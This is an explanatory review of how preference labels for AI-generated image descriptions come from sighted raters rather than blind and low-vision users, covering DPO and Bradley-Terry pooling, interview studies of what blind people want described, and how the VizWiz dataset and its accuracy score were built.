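# Sighted raters and blind users as sources of preference labels for image descriptions

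## Why sighted people supply most judgments of descriptions meant for blind people

An image description is text that stands in for a picture when the reader cannot see it. Software now writes many of these descriptions, and developers train and test that software mostly on the opinions of sighted people. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who have no sight or too little to rely on when looking at a picture, depend on the descriptions.

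*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how sighted raters and blind users could judge a description differently. A photograph shows a park with a gazebo in the middle and a sculpture on a pedestal in front. One description covers the gazebo, its six sides, its domed roof and the idyllic park around it. This works well in the Wikipedia article on gazebos but doesn't help in the article on sculpture, because it leaves the sculpture out. Suppose a sighted rater sees the photograph and description without either article, as in most crowdsourced rating. The description is accurate and reads well, and the rater can see the sculpture, so nothing seems to be missing. A blind reader of the sculpture article has only the text and cannot tell from it why the picture is there. Some of this difference comes from the missing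 article rather than from eyesight, and a sighted rater who had the article might well mark the description down too. But that rater would have to notice that the description omits something they can already see.

### How descriptions reach blind readers

On a web page, the description is usually alt text, which is written into the page's code and attached to the image. Blind users can access it with a screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Alt text dates from the dial-up years, when it also let people with slow connections avoid downloading large images. According to Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021), faster internet made it less of a priority for many users, and many photos ended up with none. Kreiss and colleagues cite estimates that alt text covers about 72% of images on frequently visited websites,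 under 6% on English-language Wikipedia and 0.1% on English-language Twitter.

Facebook began generating photo descriptions automatically in 2016. Until then, screen reader users heard the name of the person who had shared a photo in the news feed, followed by the word "photo". eWeek's *Facebook Photos on iOS Now Accessible to Blind Users* relayed an example of what they might hear afterwards: the image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors. The system identified faces, objects and themes. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) reports that its makers tested it for two weeks with 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. The system learned from millions of examples, using labels that people had supplied.

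A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can write whole paragraphs and answer follow-up questions. The app Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers, announced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, in *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind*. Apple (2026) announced more detailed AI descriptions for its screen reader, VoiceOver, in May 2026. But in January 2026, the developers of NVDA, another widely used screen reader, held built-in descriptions back from their next release because testers found the quality too low and the software slow, as Sean Budd explained in the thread *Inquiry about on-device AI image description feature in 2026.1 Alpha* (2026).

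Blind people already use AI-generated image descriptions heavily. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 60.1% of 1,780 self-selected respondents said they commonly use AI to generate image descriptions. In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) report from a separate US survey that 79% of blind and low-vision respondents had used AI for visual description, and about half of those users did so at least once a day.

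### From a choice between two texts to a trained model

Developers can adjust a VLM after its initial training with preference labels. A preference label records that a rater judged one output better than another, or gave it a score. In the usual arrangement the model writes two descriptions of the same image and a rater picks one. The developers then need a way to get from many such picks to a number for each description, and a common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on this model, which can be put as follows:

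$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two descriptions of the same input $x$ (the image, with any question or surrounding text), and $A \succ B$ means that a rater prefers $A$. $P$ is the probability of that choice, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two descriptions for that input, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. $P$ depends only on the gap between the scores, $r_A - r_B$, which equals the log-odds of the choice, the natural logarithm of $P/(1-P)$. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

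A reward model is a second model that learns to predict a description's score $r$. Developers fit it so that the choices the raters made come out as probable as possible, and then train the VLM to write texts that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For any scoring function, the best VLM under that penalty has a known form: it gives each text its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that depends on $x$ alone. That term is the same for both descriptions of an image, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as it can, written directly in terms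 of the VLM:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(c_i) - g(d_i)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \ln\frac{q_\theta(y)}{q_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over all $N$ labelled comparisons. In comparison $i$, the rater chose description $c_i$ over $d_i$. The VLM in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $q_\theta(y)$ to description $y$ given that comparison's input, and the frozen starting version assigns it $q_0(y)$. The log-ratio of these probabilities, $g(y)$, is positive if training has made the description more likely and negative if less likely. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting version, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

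Neither formula has a symbol for the rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that such methods treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. When people really want different things, fitting a single score amounts to holding a vote, and the training procedure determines the voting rule without anyone choosing it.

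### An invented example of pooled labels

The percentages in this example are made up. Take one image with a short description and a long one. Of sighted raters, 60% prefer the short text. Of blind users, 70% prefer the long one. (Kreiss and colleagues did find that BLV raters tended to favour longer descriptions and sighted raters did not, but nothing in their data corresponds to these figures.)

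The sighted group prefers the short text with log-odds of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, while the blind group prefers the long text with log-odds of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The blind group's preference is therefore about twice as strong on this scale.

A developer who has only sighted raters can reduce random error by collecting more labels, but not the error that comes from asking a different population. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval around the sighted figure runs from roughly 50% to 70%, which leaves some doubt about which text sighted people prefer. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 59% to 61%, so the developer can be nearly certain which text they prefer, but that is still the wrong answer for blind users.

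Adding blind raters to the pool helps, but slowly. If a fraction $b$ of the labels comes from blind raters, the pooled share for the short text is $0.6(1-b) + 0.3b$, or $0.6 - 0.3b$, which falls below one half only when more than a third of the labels come from blind raters.

| Share of labels from blind raters | Pooled share preferring the short text | Pooled log-odds for the short text |
|---|---|---|
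| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

The sighted group is 10 points from an even split and the blind group is 20 points away in the other direction, so one blind label balances two sighted ones. If blind users had a milder preference, say 55% for the long text, they would need to supply two thirds of the labels to balance the sighted group. A blind rater who completes fewer comparisons also has less influence, because the balance depends on the number of labels from each group. When each group supplies half the labels, the long text wins, but its log-odds of 0.20 are under a quarter of what blind users' labels alone would give.

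Training can turn a modest majority preference into a much stronger preference in the model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training on this one pair reaches its ideal end point, sighted labels alone multiply the starting model's odds of the short text over the long one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, while blind labels alone would divide those odds by about 4,800. Halpern and colleagues warn of this kind of magnification in general. They also note that many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, in which case a pool with 20% blind raters is recorded as a win for the short text.

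### Why developers turn to sighted raters

Blind people are a small part of the population, and finding them takes time. Kreiss and colleagues recruited 79 sighted raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 59 submissions. They enrolled 16 blind and low-vision (BLV) raters through email lists. Those 16 made up 21% of the two groups combined, even though the study sought both, and that share would not have been enough to change the result of the vote in the invented example. In Stanford HAI's *Creating a More Accessible Internet* (2022), Elisa Kreiss said that developers often need much more data than the BLV population can provide.

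Blind raters are in short supply, but the shortage is easy to overstate. WebAIM's survey reached 1,481 people who reported blindness. Judging hundreds of descriptions takes far more effort than filling in one questionnaire, but a large dataset does not need many raters. Thirty sighted people produced the 11,804 annotations behind Sightation, a collection of diagram descriptions for blind and low-vision learners presented in *Sightation Counts* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Thirty blind raters would take longer to find and cost more, but recruiting them is feasible.

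Many blind workers can't use the crowdsourcing marketplaces. Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, downloaded 100 survey tasks from Mechanical Turk and ran an automatic accessibility checker on them. Only two met the most basic level of the standard web accessibility guidelines. In 95, the form controls lacked the information a screen reader needs to identify them, so a worker might land on a drop-down menu with no way of telling what it was for. The team also checked a few transcription tasks by hand, and found an audio task that a blind person could have done if its instructions hadn't all been in an image with no alt text. The check is nine years old and covered mostly surveys, so the proportion may have changed, but in 2022 Kreiss and colleagues still gave inaccessible platforms as a reason for their small BLV sample. The people who post tasks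 can fix bad forms, but habit may be harder to change. *NaviNote* (2026), a paper on a navigation tool for BLV people, observes that most crowdsourcing systems treat blind users as people who request help and seldom as contributors.

Blind raters also cannot make some judgments alone, however good the form. In *Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind* (Salisbury, Kamar and Morris, 2018), crowd workers rated the helpfulness of captions for Twitter images on a five-point scale, before and after seeing each image. Machine-written captions averaged 2.56 before and 1.92 after, while captions that a person had corrected changed little, from 3.36 to 3.48. The machine captions had sounded believable, and the workers could discover that they were wrong only by looking at the images. Captioning software has improved enormously since then, but a reader still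 cannot catch a plausible false detail from the text alone.

This last reason is the only one that would still apply with an unlimited budget and perfectly accessible software, but developers use it to justify more than it supports. Raters need sight to check whether the gazebo has six sides, but sight gives them no special authority on whether a blind reader of the sculpture article wants to know. Kang and colleagues partly followed this distinction by having sighted annotators rate whether a description was factual and informative, and blind teachers rate how useful it was for particular classroom tasks.

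### Writing, rating and guessing

A proxy rater judges an output on behalf of its intended users. Sighted proxies do three different jobs, and Salisbury and colleagues had crowd workers do all three in one study of 85 tweets.

One job for sighted proxies is writing descriptions or correcting a machine's drafts, which means deciding what to include. Salisbury and colleagues were concerned that workers might not foresee what a blind reader wants to know or in how much detail. Time pressure adds to this problem. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product captions, notes that crowd workers tend to move on quickly from difficult cases. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) notes that sighted people still wrote the captions for VizWiz, a dataset that blind people helped to collect.

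Rating a description is easier for a sighted proxy than writing one, since the text already exists. This is why Kang and colleagues had a VLM write their descriptions and asked sighted people only to assess them. Writing, they argue, costs more and introduces the annotator's own habits into the data. What a rating measures then depends largely on the question. Salisbury and colleagues asked workers whether they thought visually impaired people would find a caption helpful, which requires a prediction about somebody else. A worker who picks the better of two texts may be reporting a personal taste. Both kinds of answer look like preference labels once they are in a dataset. The choice of training method does not remove the problem. Kang and colleagues chose DPO because a reward model trained on generic data may misjudge what BLV people prefer, which is a fair worry, but the preference pairs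 they used for DPO came from their sighted annotators.

The remaining job is guessing what a blind user would ask. Salisbury and colleagues hid the image from one worker, who had to question a second worker who could see it. They sorted 429 of the resulting questions into types: who is in the picture, what they are doing, where they are, and whether the picture is meant to be funny. Hiding the image puts the sighted worker closer to a blind reader's position than either of the other jobs, although the worker still has a lifetime of experience looking at pictures. The team then repeated the exercise with seven blind adults, who asked no new types of question and showed no significant difference in how often they asked each type. This is encouraging evidence for the list of types, but with only seven people, the study could have detected only a very large difference in frequency. Developers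 need to know those frequencies to decide which questions to answer when a description has room for only two.

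## What blind and low-vision people want from image descriptions

Researchers can also ask blind people directly what they want to know. In 2005, Petrie and colleagues asked five blind people, who thought the most useful information depends on where the image appears. In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) tried to find out which information people want wherever an image appears and which they want only in some places.

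### Wants across seven kinds of source

"Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?" reports interviews with 28 blind and low-vision people, each lasting between 75 minutes and two hours. Participants used their own phones to visit a few places where they expected pictures, and talked about what they found and what they would have liked to hear. The title comes from one woman's complaint that Facebook sometimes described a photo to her as "person, shoes, and trees". The researchers sorted the answers by seven kinds of source: news sites, social networks, online shops, employers' websites, dating sites, productivity software such as Word and PowerPoint, and electronic publications.

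On news sites, people wanted to know why the picture was there. One participant pointed out that a website may show only two of the 1,500 pictures a photographer took of a protest, and asked, "Why did those two pictures get chosen?" On Facebook, people wanted to know about facial expressions and what people were doing, in more detail if they knew the person. On shopping sites, they wanted a description of the object. For clothes, they wanted the colour first, then details such as sleeves, pockets and material, and also the model's build, so they could tell how the garment would fit. On an employer's site, they wanted to know whether the staff looked miserable and whether the board was a group of white men. In documents, they first wanted to know whether the image mattered or was decoration.

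Some wants turned up everywhere. The table counts the sources, out of seven, for which at least one participant wanted each kind of content.

| Number of sources | Content wanted |
|---|---|
| 7 | People present, text in the image, names of objects |
| 6 | Activity, salient objects around a person |
| 5 | Gender, race or diversity, interaction, landmarks, features of buildings |
| 4 | Names of people, facial expression, weather |
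| 3 | Attire; an object's form, fit, colour, style and material |
| 2 | Body shape, pets, logos |
| 1 | Lighting, hair colour and style, eye colour, tattoos, damage to an object |

This list includes items raised by only one participant, so it shows the range of wants, not how common they are. Stangl and colleagues also asked 13 rating-scale questions but left the scores out of their results. One participant might choose 3, the midpoint, because she didn't care, while another might choose it because the question seemed ethically complicated. This should worry anyone who collects preference labels, since datasets normally include the score but not the explanation.

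The design also doesn't separate a picture's source from its subject, since shopping sites mostly show products and social networks mostly show people. Some of the variation in the table may therefore come from what the pictures show rather than where they appeared.

### The same picture for a different purpose

Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, separated the two by asking about the same five images in each of five scenarios. They again interviewed 28 BLV people. Each scenario combined a source with a goal: learning about working conditions from a news site, buying a gift from a shop, finding out what a friend has been doing on social media, planning a trip on a travel site, or sharing one's own photo. Each person answered for all 25 combinations of image and scenario, giving 700 answers in total.

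Participants wanted different details about the same picture depending on the context. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) cites the example of a picture of a bazaar. On a news site, participants wanted to know about the bazaar itself, while for a shop they wanted details of the shirts in the picture. On social media they wanted to know why a friend had posted it, and for a trip they wanted to know about the geography and landscape.

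In all five scenarios, people wanted to know who was in the picture, their gender and style of clothing, what was happening, what food there was, and what sort of place it was, including its name, scenery, climate and general feel. Stangl and colleagues propose a core like this as a "minimum viable" description, to which a describer adds whatever the scenario calls for. Height, posture and hair colour mattered in only one scenario. Similarly, hair colour came up for only one source in the 2020 interviews. The two studies differ on gender, which people wanted in every scenario in 2021 but which came up for only five of the seven sources in 2020.

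People asked about pictures they can't see may not know which details a description could include. In the 2020 interviews, a man who had been blind from birth brought up a computer adapter on a shopping site and had the interviewer describe it. He hadn't known that the lightning bolt in the connector's name was also a picture printed on the product, and once he knew, he said "I definitely want that detail". To address this problem in the 2021 study, the researchers gave participants as much information as possible about each image before asking what a description should include, Stangl told CU Boulder (2021).

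In 2021, participants also asked about things that aren't visible, such as how the food tasted, what the photographer had intended, and what the people in the picture were feeling. A sighted describer can only infer these things, and a sighted rater who checks the description against the image could reasonably mark those inferences as unsupported.

### Race, gender and disability

People disagreed most sharply about describing a person's appearance. In the 2020 interviews, some wanted a description to mention race when the story was about social justice or culture. Others always wanted it mentioned, because sighted readers always get that information. Still others doubted that anyone can tell a person's race from a picture.

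For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users, who read image descriptions and are often described wrongly themselves. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, and 11 were transgender, non-binary or otherwise not cisgender; three were in both groups. Participants wanted descriptions to say more about people's appearance than they currently do, but were wary of including it in every description. They also thought the right wording depends on what the describer knows about the person. One woman said she would probably describe herself to a blind audience as Latina with caramel brown skin, since "brown" alone covers so many shades.

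Bennett, who is blind, recruited through activist groups, and the team acknowledges that its participants were probably more willing than most to talk about identity. The interviews therefore describe the considerations well but can't reliably show how many blind people share each view.

The study weakens the case for leaving factual checks to sighted raters. A rater who approves "a woman in a red coat" can check the coat, but can judge gender only by how the person looks to them. The person in the photograph is better placed to know, and practical advice now reflects this. CU Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* recommends mentioning features such as hair and clothing if they matter to the context, and using the words people use for themselves if the describer knows them. An AI model captioning a stranger's photo usually has no access to those words.

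### What describers are told to do

Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main standard for accessible websites, any content that isn't text should have a text alternative. Bennett and colleagues summarise the guidelines as saying that a good description conveys the most important information a viewer would get from the image but not from the surrounding text. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel reviewed WCAG and several other guides and found common advice that descriptions should be objective, as concise as possible, and suited to the page in content and vocabulary, and that purely decorative images may need no description.

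Blind interviewees agree that a description should suit the page. But an instruction to include what is most important leaves the describer to decide what that is, and most describers don't use screen readers. The guides also give little advice on when and how to describe a person's appearance.

People disagree more about brevity. One of the 2020 participants, aged 18, had loved detailed descriptions when she was younger but no longer had time for them, and didn't need to hear about a bird flying over the people. Another wanted as many details as possible in almost every circumstance: "I'd rather be on sensory overload". Some saw full detail as a matter of equal access, while others found it boring or distracting. The advice to be concise fails people who want more detail. It makes most sense for ordinary alt text, where everyone gets the same words and has to listen to them in order. Software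 that can answer follow-up questions can start with a short description and give the rest when asked.

Some evidence also favors objective descriptions. One man did not want a third party's opinion on whether someone on a dating site was handsome, though participants were more open to a subjective assessment from a person they knew. The requests for intent, mood and taste in the 2021 study favor more subjective descriptions, as does some work on art. Van Hyning and Chundury (2026), in *Metadata is wonderful, but there's a coldness to it*, held design sessions at the Library of Congress in which blind and sighted participants worked out what information they valued in descriptions of historical images. The complaint in the title is hard to reconcile with a rule that descriptions should only be factual.

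Leaving even decorative images undescribed carries some risk, because a reader who gets no description can't tell whether the image is decorative or someone neglected to describe it. One participant in a 2020 study didn't care about placeholder images. Another, asked about job sites, said she was still trying to work out whether those pages had pictures, and had assumed that any undescribed ones were decorative.

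### Giving the model the rest of the page

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel also tested whether software could apply the advice about context. They built a Chrome extension that describes an image when the user selects it. The extension collects the page's text, title and URL, along with any existing alt text, and scores each piece of text for relevance to the image based on its position and content. It then sends the image and the visually relevant details to OpenAI's GPT-4V. The user gets a short description and a long one.

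Twelve blind and low-vision (BLV) people who often used AI description tools compared image descriptions that a model wrote with and without the text of the surrounding page. On a page selling a sofa, the model without this context described a classically styled room, with its curtains, rug and flowers, and a sofa in "velvet-like fabric". With the context, it concentrated on the sofa and called the texture chenille. The participants frequently preferred the descriptions with context and rated them significantly higher for quality, relevance, plausibility and how well they could imagine the image. All 12 wanted to use them in future. Kreiss and colleagues also found that BLV raters consider how well a description fits its surroundings.

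The chenille shows how a preference label can go wrong. A model that had only the photograph described the fabric as velvet, and a rater might make the same mistake. The rater could then mark down the better description for calling it chenille. A system can also take a detail from the page that doesn't apply to the picture. Participants worried that people might trust specific details more than they should.

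### Preferences among AI-written descriptions

More recent studies ask blind people to judge what current models write, though the groups remain small. In *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with eight blind and low-vision people in South Korea on descriptions of streets and interiors for navigation. In the first round, six people each compared ten pairs of descriptions. A small open model wrote one description in each pair, and GPT-4o mini, a larger commercial model, wrote the other as a revision meant to improve on the small models' drafts. Participants rated each description overall and on whether it reduced their fear, gave them something they could act on, said enough, and was concise.

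The participants mostly preferred the small models' versions and found the revisions overcautious or redundant. They liked an overview followed by details. In a second round with four people, two of them new, most preferred a fixed template built on that order. The scores for sufficiency and conciseness varied widely. Sufficiency had a correlation of 0.33 with the overall score, so it explains only about a tenth of that score's variation ($0.33^2 \approx 0.11$). Newer models have long since replaced the ones in this test, so the ranking is of little use now. The preference for a predictable structure may last longer, because listeners who know the order can stop once they have what they need.

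*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) also reports a strong preference for a consistent format, found across two rounds of study. Its design is so close to An's that the two should probably count as one piece of evidence. The researchers then used the main factors behind the blind participants' preferences to set up a larger evaluation with sighted people, who were easier to reach. This is a reasonable way to get more from a small sample, but it can capture only the preferences that a handful of people happened to show.

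Video adds the problem of timing, because audio description, a spoken track that narrates what is on screen, usually fits between lines of dialogue. Jiang, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *It's Kind of Context Dependent*, surveyed 85 BLV people and interviewed 15 of them. Interviewees wanted descriptions of how-to videos to cover actions and equipment, but for short social media clips they cared more about the people, their clothes and the setting. One survey respondent would not watch a horror film without audio description, and another didn't want a narrator talking over a song at a concert.

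In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind and low-vision participants compared professional audio description with a version by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human version in 15 of 28 comparisons (53.6%) and praised its flow, concise phrasing and fit around the dialogue. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%, and the true uncertainty is greater because each person judged several videos. The result is compatible with a clear human lead or a modest AI lead. Preferences also differed a good deal by person and genre, which the overall figure doesn't show.

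The gap between what blind people want and what models produce is easier to see in descriptions of art. Doore and colleagues found that even curators' careful descriptions lacked the spatial information a blind visitor needs to build a mental picture. In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) later had three commercial models describe the same 50 artworks. All 150 descriptions conveyed colour, but only 16% to 18% used explicit layout words such as "left" or "foreground", partly because the prompt asked for colour, texture and mood and didn't mention layout. Nagarajan didn't test the descriptions with blind listeners, so we don't know how much they would miss the layout.

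### How blind people differ from one another

The 2020 interviewees included ten people with no direct visual experience of images and seven with low vision. Stangl and colleagues recruited for this mix but analysed the answers by source, leaving the effect of sight history for later work. They did note that the wish for detail may depend on having once been able to see. The woman who preferred sensory overload had lost her sight at 32, two years before the interview, and said that details help "paint the picture". The woman who could do without the bird had been blind from birth. Their answers fit that idea, but the second woman had once enjoyed the details she now skipped, so lack of time explains her answer just as well.

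Jiang and colleagues note that people with low vision may want less detail in video descriptions than people with no vision. They also cite a study by Chmiel and Mazur, who compared audience members by level of vision and by when they lost it, and concluded that moderate descriptions could meet most people's needs. This is the best argument against overemphasizing the differences. If everyone gets the same soundtrack or alt text, it makes sense to aim for a good compromise. But that compromise may not be what most people would choose, and a model that writes a new description for each request doesn't have to give everyone the same one.

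Some groups hardly appear in this research. All 15 of Jiang's interviewees identified as blind, although 45 of the 85 survey respondents had low vision. In An's first round, all participants developed their impairment at age seven or later. The people who tested context-aware descriptions used AI tools often. Beginners, who may not know what they can ask for, are the least studied.

"The blind user's preference" is therefore shorthand for a distribution over people and situations. Pooling their labels gives a weighted average, just as pooling sighted and blind raters does, but with a term for each person in each situation:

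$$\bar P(A \succ B) = \sum_k w_k\, P_k(A \succ B)$$

$P_k$ is the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ for person-and-situation $k$, and $w_k$ is the fraction of the labels that come from $k$. Suppose half the labels come from people who choose the short text 90% of the time and half from people who choose the long text 90% of the time. The pooled share for each text is 50%, the same as if nobody had a preference. A model that gives everyone the same text matches half of these choices, whichever text it picks, but a model that can tell the two groups apart matches 90% by giving each group the text it usually chooses.

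Developers can learn which description someone wants in different ways, depending on why preferences differ. When preferences depend on where the image appears, the software can identify the source from the web page. For a lasting preference about detail, it could offer a setting that the user changes once. What someone needs at a given moment is harder to know in advance, and the software may have to let them ask.

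### What people say and what they do

Most of this evidence comes from interviews and ratings of prepared texts. None of the 28 people in the 2020 study had ever visited a dating site, but all of them could say what they would want from photo descriptions on one. They had to imagine the situation, as a sighted proxy rater does, though they were far better placed to do so. Choices made in actual use, such as the questions blind people sent to VizWiz, don't require this kind of imagining.

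Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. Participants used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which described a photo in one sentence and then took questions. They asked at least one follow-up in 375 of 551 entries (68%), usually to get a less obvious visual detail or the exact words on a label. They rated their satisfaction with the app 4.13 out of 5 on average, but some of the low scores came from having to ask question after question. One participant reported no issues but added, "It just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!"

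The researchers kept the opening description to one sentence to see what people would ask, so the 68% doesn't show that people want longer descriptions two thirds of the time. Asking fewer questions is ambiguous too, because participants did so when a quick overview was enough, but also when they were in public and didn't want others to hear them dictate a question. In Bennett's study, 24 of 25 participants frequently ignored social media images that had no description. A platform's logs would show little engagement with those images, even though the participants said they would engage if somebody described them.

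Usage data also gives more weight to the most active users. The four most active people in the diary study made 200 of the 551 entries, or 36%, and the four least active made 31, under 6%. A model trained on those conversations without adjusting for this would disproportionately reflect four people's habits. All 20 participants were also already experienced users of such apps.

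## Who asks and who answers in the VizWiz data

The VizWiz datasets began with a phone app of the same name, which blind people used to photograph something in front of them and ask a question about it. Sighted people supplied nearly everything else in the data, including the answers researchers use to score AI models.

### From a photo of a can to a test item

Bigham, Jayant and colleagues (2010) tested the first version of the VizWiz app with 11 blind iPhone users for a week. One user photographed a can and recorded the question, "Can you please tell me what this can is?" The app sent both to workers on Mechanical Turk. After three minutes, one worker answered "chickpeas". More than five minutes later, two others answered "beans" and "Goya Beans", and the user had to decide what to make of the three replies.

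Participants asked 82 questions, and workers could answer 55 of them (67%) from the photo. Seventeen photos were too blurry and nine were too dark. The first reply was correct in 71 cases, counting accurate explanations of why a photo didn't help. The app also invited participants to leave a spoken comment after each answer, so this small trial recorded blind users' opinions of the answers as well as their questions.

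The public version of VizWiz came out in May 2011, and over four years 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions. Gurari, Li and colleagues turned part of this collection into a dataset for visual question answering (answering questions about images), described in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018). They started with 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them anonymously. Crowd workers transcribed the recorded questions so that nobody could recognise the askers' voices. The team dropped 7,477 items with no usable question, and crowd workers and in-house experts removed about 7,300 more, mostly because the photo might identify someone. The finished dataset has 31,173 questions.

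The privacy filter was necessary, but it changed which needs appear in the dataset. It removed any photo showing part of a person's face, as well as addressed mail, prescriptions and financial statements. Blind interviewees often want to know about people's expressions, and blind people obviously may need help reading mail and prescriptions. A developer who treated the dataset as a representative sample of blind people's questions would underestimate how often they need this kind of help.

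Gurari and colleagues didn't reuse the app's original answers, because speed came first in the app. They collected ten new answers to each question from workers in the United States, who saw the photo and the typed question. Workers were to answer with a brief phrase rather than a full sentence, writing "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor and "Unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. They were also to answer as most other people would, which meant predicting other workers' answers rather than thinking about what the asker needed. Gurari and colleagues say the answers should represent "common sense from sighted people".

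| Part of the data | Who supplied it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | Blind user | What the person wanted to know about, as well as they could frame it |
| Spoken question | Blind user | The need, in the person's own words |
| Removal of private items | Crowd workers and in-house experts | A judgment of risk |
| Ten short answers | Sighted crowd workers | What they saw, and what they thought most people would say |
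| "Unanswerable" or "Unsuitable Image" | The same workers | A judgment that the photo isn't good enough |
| Five captions (added in 2020) | Sighted crowd workers | What they thought might matter to a blind person |

No row contains a blind person's opinion of an answer. The first two rows also depend on the assumption that the public app's users were blind. Researchers infer this from the app's purpose, because the app collected no demographic information.

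### How ten answers become one score

Gurari and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if at least half of its ten answers were "Unanswerable" or "Unsuitable Image", which was true of 28.6% of questions. For 73% of questions, at least four workers gave identical answers after software had cleaned up spelling, punctuation and filler words. For another 15.5%, exactly three did.

The accuracy measure comes from an earlier dataset by Antol and colleagues. It gives full marks to any answer that at least three workers gave:

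$$\text{accuracy}(a) = \min\left(\frac{m(a)}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer and $m(a)$ is the number of workers, out of ten, who gave exactly that answer. (The standard scoring code applies this to every set of nine workers and averages the results, which gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for one, two and three matches.)

Suppose the can holds Goya chickpeas, and ten workers answer as follows. The numbers are invented.

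| Model's answer | Workers who gave it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| beans | 5 | 1 |
| chickpeas | 2 | 0.67 |
| unanswerable | 2 | 0.67 |
| goya beans | 1 | 0.33 |
| goya chickpeas | 0 | 0 |

The best answer for someone about to cook scores zero, and declining to answer scores as well as "chickpeas". This example is unfavorable to the measure, but this kind of disagreement is common. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied why workers' answers differ in *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*. For VizWiz questions that involve reading text, differences in the level of detail played a part in 81% of cases and synonyms in 66%. Workers may also be looking at different parts of the image. *VQA Therapy* (2023), which traces each answer to a region of the image, found that questions about text tend to have answers in more than one place.

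Gurari and colleagues measured human accuracy by scoring each worker's answer against the other nine, and got 0.75. In the invented example, the five workers who said "beans" would each score 1, the four who agreed with one other person would each score a third, and the last would score 0. Their average is 0.63, while a model that answers "beans" scores 1. A model can therefore score higher than the human average by learning which answer is most popular, without being more useful than any of the workers.

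The best model in the 2018 tests scored 0.475, and much of that came from labeling questions unanswerable. When Gurari and colleagues sorted the questions by type of answer, 34.6% were unanswerable. (This is more than 28.6%, presumably because "unanswerable" can be the most common answer to a question without making up half of the answers.) The model scored 0.776 on these questions, which contributes $0.346 \times 0.776 \approx 0.27$ to the total, more than half of it. On the 59% of questions that had an answer other than yes, no, or a number, it scored only 0.294.

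### What people asked

Brady, Morris and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People*, studied the public app's first year, when 5,329 users asked 40,748 questions. In the random sample of 1,000 questions they categorized, users wanted to know what something was in 41%, wanted a description in 24% and wanted text read out in 17%. The remaining 17% were mostly failed recordings. Food and drink was the most common subject, at 28% of photos, while people and animals together made up 5%. Only 4% of questions called for an opinion, such as whether an outfit matched.

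Estimates of how many questions concern colour range from 11.5% to 27%. In the 2010 trial, 22 of the 82 questions (27%) asked for a colour. In Brady's sample, colour accounts for nearly half of the description requests, or about 11.5% of all questions. Zeng and colleagues found that 22% of answerable questions require colour recognition. Brady's figure is lower than Zeng's partly because Brady and colleagues gave each question a single category, while Zeng and colleagues had workers tick every skill an answer would need.

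New users often photographed things they would have recognised by touch, such as a cane, presumably to test the app. Needs also changed with experience. Among the 25 most active users, requests to read text rose from 4% of sampled questions from their first week to 46% of those from their latest.

Brady and colleagues also tried to judge how urgently each person needed an answer. They rated 68% of the questions as needing an answer within ten minutes, but when a second researcher rated 50 of the questions, the two agreed only slightly more than by chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Brady and colleagues note that urgency may be hard for anyone but the asker to judge. Even when photos and questions come from blind people, researchers still have to guess what those people wanted.

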